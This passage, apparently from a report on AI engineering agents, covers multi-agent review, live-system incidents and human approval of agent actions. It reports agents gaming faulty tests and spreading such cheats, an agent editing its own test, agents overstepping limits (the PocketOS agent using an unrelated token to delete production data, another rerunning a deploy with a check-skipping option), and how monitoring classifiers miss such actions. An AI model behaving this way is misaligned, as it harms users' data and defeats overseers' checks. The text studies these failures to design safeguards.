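Using models from different developers only partly prevents shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise finds that changing the model family or prompt style does not remove shared errors.

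Two reviews by different models can still find more errors than two reviews by the same model, though they also miss many. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of Claude's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from combining models. Some records of Claude's reviews were incomplete.

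Some designers of engineering agents are more optimistic. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) describes pairs of agents that run on the same model, where one produces a mesh or a code check and the other reviews it. It argues that different instructions are enough to expose errors that a single agent would miss. The results with separate coders and testers partly support this. In the mesh review, the second agent also counts the features in the original image instead of relying on the first agent's count. But if the image is ambiguous, both agents may still misread it in the same way.

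### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding agents can also reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to detect at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

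In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most five for two other models.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice the harm to patients, and to fix it once they had noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only four points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

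Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, reviews of each coder's work, and reviews with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined two measures:

- The manager wrote a document with safety requirements for the complete system and gave it to every coder.
- One coder became the safety lead, with responsibility for the complete system and permission to change any file.

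With both measures, the teams performed about as safely as single agents on the sepsis task. They also worked best together on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. One model still fell eight points short, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on that task. The study covers only Claude models, and its safety scores partly reflect how the agents balanced conflicting goals.

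A team of agents working on the bracket could fail in the same way. One agent might draw the part, another set up the simulation and a third write the report, each with its own reviewer, while nobody checks that all three used the same load. One agent should check the complete chain against the requirements.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents also learn from one another which shortcuts pass a check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

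Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. In effect, the agents learned from the automatic test that cheating was allowed. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, and results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

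An AI reviewer can catch almost every cheat and still fail to prevent later ones. In one experiment, a reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway.

Early warnings helped. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated. When the cheat was already labeled "accepted", 82 percent cheated despite the warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record may also help, but the study did not test this.

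### Which checks are safe to automate?

A check is safest to automate when people fix the criterion beforehand and the agent cannot change it. In *EngiAgent* (2026), a system for open-ended engineering problems, the harness prompts its AI checker to "adopt more lenient verification standards" after several failed rounds, so a design that keeps failing may pass without having improved. Limiting retries and then having a person decide avoids this. The agent also should not be able to edit the test, because the ChipOmni agent edited one while designing a processor.

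A check should compare the agent's result with a value from outside the agent's own work. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that tests its calculation engine on standard cases, some with reference values from a separate model in ANSYS, a commercial simulation program. The system then checks the agent's structural model for misread values, such as a span entered as the total length, before running the full calculation.

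People should also try the check on both good and bad examples before relying on it. The physics checks in the GEOS study caught all 15 planted violations and passed the valid case. This trial matters even more for an AI checker, because skill at doing a job is a poor predictor of skill at checking it. In the study by Hamdi and colleagues, models wrote tests that had to accept correct finite-element code and reject faulty code. The model that wrote the best code succeeded with only about half of its tests, while the best test writer succeeded with 83 percent.

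For the bracket, fixed code can safely compare the load in the solver file with the required 4.9 kN and check the stress and support forces against the stage gate's limits. A second agent can compare the drawing with the written requirements and list possible contradictions, but an empty list is not enough reason to accept the bracket.

### A requirement nobody wrote down

All of these checks compare the work with something a person has specified. When the specification is incomplete, someone has to know what the user meant. *MarkovSim* (2026) reports 18 simulation runs in which an agent stopped 134 times for review by a stand-in for the supervising engineer. The reviewer made 27 corrections, all about what the model was supposed to represent, such as the direction of a load, and none about the software.

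Suppose the bracket will hang in a part of the factory that workers hose down every night. The requirements list the load, the space, the bolts and the standard, but not the water. The agent chooses unprotected steel, and the bracket passes every check on load, stress and dimensions. Fixed code cannot catch the missing coating because no rule requires one. A second agent might suggest asking about corrosion, but only someone who knows the factory can say that the bracket will get wet.

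## What goes wrong when agents act on live systems?

A live system is one that people already depend on, such as a customer database or the controller of a running machine. An agent that gets a simulation wrong can correct the input file and try again, but if it deletes the wrong database, the loss may be permanent, and checking the result afterwards is too late. People also have little time to step in. In two cases from 2026, agents did their damage in nine seconds and in 103 seconds.

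### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its customers' data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a virtual disk called a volume. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on Friday, 24 April 2026:

1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
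2. It ran into a credential that did not match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses.
4. The agent sent Railway one command, volumeDelete, with the ID of a volume. The volume held the production data, which customers were using. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.
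5. Nine seconds later the data was gone, and so, as far as Crane could tell, were the backups on the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

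Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the language model wrote it afterwards, though many news reports treated it as a confession. Crane and Railway do agree that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

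### Two accounts of the token and the backups

Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited and that each one gives full control. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and can be limited to a single environment such as staging. The token the agent found covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required.

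A token with access to less of the system might not have saved the database. The three kinds of token that Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects they can access, but not in which actions they allow. The token was presumably used to manage web addresses in the production environment, so even if Crane had limited it to that environment, the agent could still have used it to delete the production volume. Crane asks for tokens that are also limited by operation, and a token that could change only web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

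The two also differ on the backups. Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the command made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site.

Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, during which the user could cancel, but the API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had also lost a volume through the API. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong one of two volumes while trying to fix a conflict between them. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to the API and to the backups.

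### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a software project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reconstructs the case from the developer's account.

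The old copy contained 614 junctions. A Windows junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions into the project the developer was working on and deleted what it found there.

The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files. The script deleted about 540 files per second. The agent then told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

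The deletion also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, kept the project's history. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and the developer has since deleted the original post.

### Amazon's disputed outage

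In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's explanation and blamed user error. It said an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region. Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

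The two explanations are compatible, since the agent may have chosen a drastic repair that the permissions allowed. But they lead to different remedies. If only the permissions were at fault, Amazon could correct the role and let agents continue as before. If the agent's choice also mattered, it could make a similar choice wherever it legitimately has permission to delete.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages in its retail business, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed that account too, saying that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. The reports are therefore poor evidence that AI-written code caused the outages or that Amazon adopted a general sign-off rule.

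### Overreach and honest mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates two causes that are easy to confuse. An agent overreaches, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, when it understands the goal but does more than the user authorised. It makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, such as by taking a shared database for a test copy. Anthropic also considers hijacking by planted instructions and models with their own goals, but nothing in the accounts above suggests either.

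Anthropic's internal incident log contains several examples of overreach. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. Another tried to deploy software and, when the deployment failed a preliminary check, reran the command with an option that skipped the check.

The 48,000-file case was an honest mistake, because replacing the mirror was part of the job and the agent did not realise where the junctions led. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar mistake from July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. In another case, the agent mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup, according to *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware).

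Agents from other companies make such mistakes too. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and that it went on to delete about 700 GB from the rest of the drive.

A reviewer can often spot overreach by comparing the command with the request. For example, a routine task in staging doesn't call for deleting a volume. An honest mistake is harder to spot because the command matches the request, but the agent has a fact about the system wrong. To catch it, someone has to check which database the address points to, or count the files the script would delete.

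The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode has the same difficulty. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps the agent from swaying the reviewer toward a bad decision, but it also means that the reviewer could check a cleanup script but would not have a folder listing that showed junctions.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach, and about nine (17 percent) got through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, it blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

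### Which safeguard would have stopped each case?

| Case | Approval prompt | Narrower permissions | Delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, if the person read the command | Yes, if the token could not delete volumes | Yes, because Crane noticed within minutes |
| 48,000 files | Probably not | Yes, if the script could write only to the mirror | Yes, the files would have been recoverable |
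| AWS, December 2025 | Possibly, with a second engineer | Yes, by Amazon's account | Only if the service kept running during the delay |

An approval prompt for the PocketOS command would have shown the word volumeDelete next to a long ID. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the word alone should have alarmed a reviewer, though a reviewer might still have missed it. The reviewer could not have learned from the ID that the volume held production data. A better prompt would give the volume's name, its environment and the service that uses it.

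In the 48,000-file case, the developer would have seen a script that deleted an old copy, which was a reasonable way to do the job. To find the fault, the developer would have had to know that the copy contained junctions and how the script handled them. A dry run, which lists the files a script would delete without deleting them, would have made the problem much easier to see, because it would have listed 55,550 files when the copy held only 7,332. The harness could compare the two numbers and stop by itself.

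Narrower permissions limit an agent even when nobody is paying attention. For the mirror, the operating system or a sandbox would have to check where each path leads, because a rule that checks only the path's name would still allow deletion through a junction. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux programs.

An agent that runs under an engineer's account can usually do everything that engineer can do. Engineers often need wide access for emergencies and use it rarely and carefully, but an agent may use it during a routine task. Giving the agent its own account, with only the access the task needs, avoids this and makes it clear from the logs whether the agent or the engineer took an action.

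Part of the remedy is to keep tokens where agents can't read them. The PocketOS agent could use the token because it was in a readable file. Railway also offers a connection for agents that keeps no token on disk. The user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent may reach and gives it short-lived access to a fixed set of tools. This prevents commands outside the set, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore cannot go rogue goes too far.

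### Backups and delayed deletion

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. The developer in the 48,000-file case had a version history inside the folder that the script erased, and PocketOS had backups on the same volume as the data. These copies could have undone a bad edit, but a single command or script could delete them along with the data. A copy on another system, under a different login, would have survived.

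A backup also takes work to restore and lacks any changes made since. PocketOS was running again within about 30 hours, but with three months of records missing. In the July case that Antipov describes, the backups restored only part of the database. A firm has to decide how much recent work it can tolerate losing, back up at least that often, and occasionally test that it can restore the copy.

Delayed deletion loses no data if someone cancels it in time. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have run until Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once, but a firm whose staff first looked on Monday morning would have missed the window. The warning also has to reach a person, not only the agent that gave the command.

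A delay can also confuse the user. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported to Railway that deletions had no effect and kept repeating them, because the volumes still appeared in the list. The volumes were still within the 48-hour delay. An agent could make the same mistake and look for another way to delete the data, so the system should show that a deletion is pending and when it will take effect.

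Deletion delays and recycle bins do not help when an agent overwrites data instead of deleting it. If an agent sets every rental price to zero, for example, the firm needs backups from several points in time, including one from before the error. Even a full recovery does not undo what happened in the meantime, such as cars rented out for free.

### From databases to machines

Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers that control physical processes. For the hoist on the lifting bracket, this would be a small industrial computer, the controller, which reads the buttons and sensors many times a second and drives the motor. An agent with access to it could change three kinds of things:

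- The controller code decides what the machine does, for example when the motor slows down near the top.
- A set point is a target value that the code uses, such as a lifting speed of 0.2 m/s.
- A safety trip forces the machine into a safe state. On the hoist, a switch near the top cuts power to the motor and applies the brake before the hook hits the frame.

A change to a set point looks the most harmless, since it is only a number and anyone can change it back. But it can defeat a safety trip without touching it. Suppose the switch sits 10 cm below the point where the hook would hit the frame, and the brake slows the hook by 0.5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is

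s = v² / (2a),

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 0.2 m/s, the hook stops after 4 cm. If an agent doubles the speed to shorten each lift, the stopping distance rises to 16 cm. The switch works exactly as designed, and the hook still hits the frame.

The problem may go unnoticed for weeks, because the hook reaches the switch only when the ordinary control has failed to stop it. A test of normal lifts would show only that the hoist had become faster. The engineer can prevent the problem by setting a speed limit in the motor drive that neither the agent nor the controller can change.

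The safeguards for data also work differently for physical machinery. A technician can restore yesterday's controller code, but that does not straighten a bent hook or help someone under a falling load. Operators can hold new code for 48 hours before loading it into the controller, but they cannot put that delay between a wrong command and the movement it causes. Cutting the power can also be unsafe. A hoist can stop with its brake on, but a chemical reactor may need its cooling pumps to keep running.

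### Why safety trips are independent of the controller

Suppose a fault in the controller sends the hook too high once every ten years on average, and the trip fails one time in 100 when needed. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the hook hits the frame

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year,

or once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one in ten of the controller faults also disables the trip, because both run on the same computer or because an agent can edit both. The rate becomes

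0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011 times a year,

or about once in 90 years. The trip itself is as reliable as before, but the shared cause makes the accident about 11 times as frequent.

For this reason, process plants normally give safety functions their own sensors, logic and valves or switches. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, requires enough separation that the ordinary control system does not compromise the safety system. The people and programs that make changes to the two systems also have to be separate, because two separate computers offer much less protection if one agent holds the passwords to both.

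This separation failed in 2017, when intruders used malware known as Triton to reprogram safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch to block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed programming. The intruders' changes triggered a shutdown, which led to the attack's discovery. The same switch, set to block new programs, would stop an agent from altering a safety trip by mistake.

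In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (OT). The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. They ask operators to keep people in the decision loop and to plan for a safe state if the AI fails. They also favour designs that send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in.

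Under these conditions, an agent can read the hoist's records, find out why lifts are slow, write new controller code and test it on a simulator. A technician can then load the code while the hoist is stopped and empty, run the hook up to the switch at the new speed, and measure how far it travels before it stops.

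## Do people catch dangerous steps when asked to approve them?

People approve most of the dangerous commands an agent shows them, at least when such commands are rare and prompts are frequent. An approval prompt could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but only if someone had read the command instead of clicking through. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people notice a dangerous or faulty step, and some point to ways of raising that rate.

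### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

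The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6 percent). The classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how many times the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
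| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused only six, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

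The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many harmless prompts, would produce this pattern. Differences between testers could also account for part of the drop, because people who click quickly may get through more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue cannot explain all the misses, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

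### What a 97 percent approval rate means

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

Users reject far more of the plans that Claude Code presents, 39 percent. Many of these rejections may be unrelated to danger, because sending a plan back is a normal way to improve it. But the rejections suggest that people read plans and are willing to say no.

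Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a script but not what the script will do.

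### How the classifier decides

Auto mode handles each action in up to three steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A fast filter judges the remaining actions with a single yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.

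In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of overreaching ones. Adding the slower step cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17 percent. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. A firm might accept more interruptions to reduce misses on a server that controls a plant.

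When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier checks whether an action is harmful and whether the user authorised it, not whether the engineering is right. If an agent changes the load in the bracket's solver file from 4.9 kN to 490 N, the fixed rules allow it because it is an ordinary edit inside the project folder. The 89 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to wrong loads, supports or materials.

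### How strong is Anthropic's evidence?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to be chance, but the experiment leaves several questions open:

- The testers were not working on their own code, and a wrong approval cost them nothing. An engineer whose own server is at risk might read more carefully.
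- Anthropic does not break the results down by experience, so the 13.6 percent may not apply to people who run servers for a living.
- The results do not include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. A reviewer who blocked everything would catch 100 percent of the dangerous ones.
- The planted commands were clearly dangerous. Real overreach is often less obvious, which may be why the classifier missed 17 percent of the real cases but 11 percent of the planted commands.

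The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

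Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages also refer to flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if that mode were no safer.

Outside reactions have been mixed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81 percent of overreaching actions. They attribute this to the different kind of task rather than to an error in Anthropic's figures. In a personal blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points to the 11 percent it still missed. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto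 mode resists planted instructions, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic sensibly advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves, but its own experiment suggests that a routine approval prompt is a poor way to do so. The reviewer needs time, a clear description of what the change will affect, and few other prompts to answer.

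### An experiment in which people caught more

People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the task, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

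Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. More than a third of the prompts should have been refused, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. The overreaching actions also involved everyday matters that people could judge without technical knowledge. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

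Participants still let many actions through. Of the 34 people asked to approve or reject every action, 30 allowed the assistant to phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven allowed it to announce publicly that the user was travelling. People seem to refuse an action when they can picture the harm, which is difficult when a prompt shows only a command and a long ID.

### Automation bias and rare dangers

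One explanation comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" to agents. Bainbridge observed that the more a system automates, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. An engineer who has not followed an agent's last 40 steps is similarly unprepared when asked to approve the forty-first.

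Mitchell and colleagues also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People responding to an approval prompt are prone to this because the agent has already chosen the action. A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable.

Rare dangers are also harder to notice. When people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, they miss a larger share of targets if few images contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. If it also applies to approval prompts, people will become worse at spotting dangerous actions as agents become safer and propose fewer of them.

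*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice faults in an agent's work. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two visibly failed a test, and two passed the tests but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

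Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. When they missed one, they still rated their certainty at four or five out of five 79 percent of the time. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 that came after an intervening correct task. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best. But it fits the results on rare dangers, because a single success may make checking seem unnecessary.

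Knowing about the risks does not seem to stop developers from approving actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

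Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of the others. The 65 developers who work on safety-critical systems also reported doing it more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on people's own estimates and cannot show what causes these differences, but a firm should not assume that experience with dangerous systems makes someone read every prompt.

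### How fewer prompts can catch more

If attention is limited, asking about every action can be less safe than asking about some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulated reviewer whose reliability depends on the number of prompts so far. For prompt number n, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of prompts that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to prompt 25, 80 percent at prompt 35, and 20 percent from prompt 65 on.

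Turan applied this model to 125 agent actions, which a language model and fixed rules had scored for risk. When the simulated reviewer saw all of them, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 percent, 42 percent got through, even though some dangerous actions ran without any review. These figures come from a simulation rather than real reviewers, and the overall pattern follows from the model's assumption that people tire.

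If one of 100 prompts is dangerous, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the same simulated reviewer catches it about 56 percent of the time. If a filter leaves only 25 prompts for the reviewer but lets 10 percent of dangerous actions run without approval, the reviewer catches all the remaining dangerous actions, or 90 percent of the total. In this example, the filter improves safety as long as it misses less than about 44 percent of dangerous actions.

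Real people are less reliable than this. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Showing people fewer prompts of the same kind would therefore probably still leave most dangerous commands undetected, so the prompts themselves also have to change.

### Larger decisions with more information

A person can approve a plan instead of each step. In a survey of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give reviewers the most information. But most prompts in commercial products show only a command on a single line.

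In the bracket job, one approval could replace 40 prompts to run the mesher and the solver. The engineer would approve the 4.9 kN load, the supports, the steel and the folder the agent may write to. The harness would then allow any action within those limits and prompt the engineer again only when the agent tried to exceed them.

This would also match what developers want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when instructions are ambiguous.

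Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts make clear what an action will do and whether the user can undo it. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A harness that stops asking after ten approvals could permanently allow an action that the user approved without paying attention. Users should also be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent that is refused one way of deleting a folder might otherwise try another.

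A clearer display does not guarantee better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. A firm that introduces a new approval screen should measure how many errors people catch with it rather than whether they like it.

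Rules set in advance can also fail if they leave the decision for later. A second group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6 percent for people who approved each action. When a prompt asked them about an overreaching action, they approved it two thirds of the time.

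The experiment can't show why these participants approved so much, and the four categories were broad. But only ten of 35 people chose "never" for private information, even though it would have worked well because the task didn't require any. For the hoist, the equivalent of "never" is to forbid the agent from changing the safety trip, rather than have it ask each time.

### Limits on a reviewer's load

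*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends limiting how many reviews each person does in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the agents' work requires more reviews than the limit allows, the firm slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Low-risk actions that are easy to undo can go through automatic checks instead.

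No study here gives a safe number of prompts per hour, but arithmetic can rule out some workloads. If an engineer needs two minutes to find out which database a command will affect, they can review at most 30 commands an hour, even if they do nothing else. An agent that asks for approval 200 times an hour leaves 18 seconds for each request. Participants in Yan's experiment who approved every action took about eight seconds per prompt, and those prompts required no technical investigation.

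Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how much time reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. A sudden drop in time per decision may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests, although it can also mean that the requests have become simpler. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and reverse its actions, and they will find it hard to refuse a request if they are blamed for every delay.

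Another recommendation is that people keep doing some of the work themselves, which addresses Bainbridge's concern about lost skills. An engineer who still sets up a stress analysis now and then is more likely to recognise a bad one.

### Planted errors

Reid and colleagues recommend that firms test whether their reviewers notice problems by planting known errors among the requests and recording how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment used the same method, with one planted command per person.

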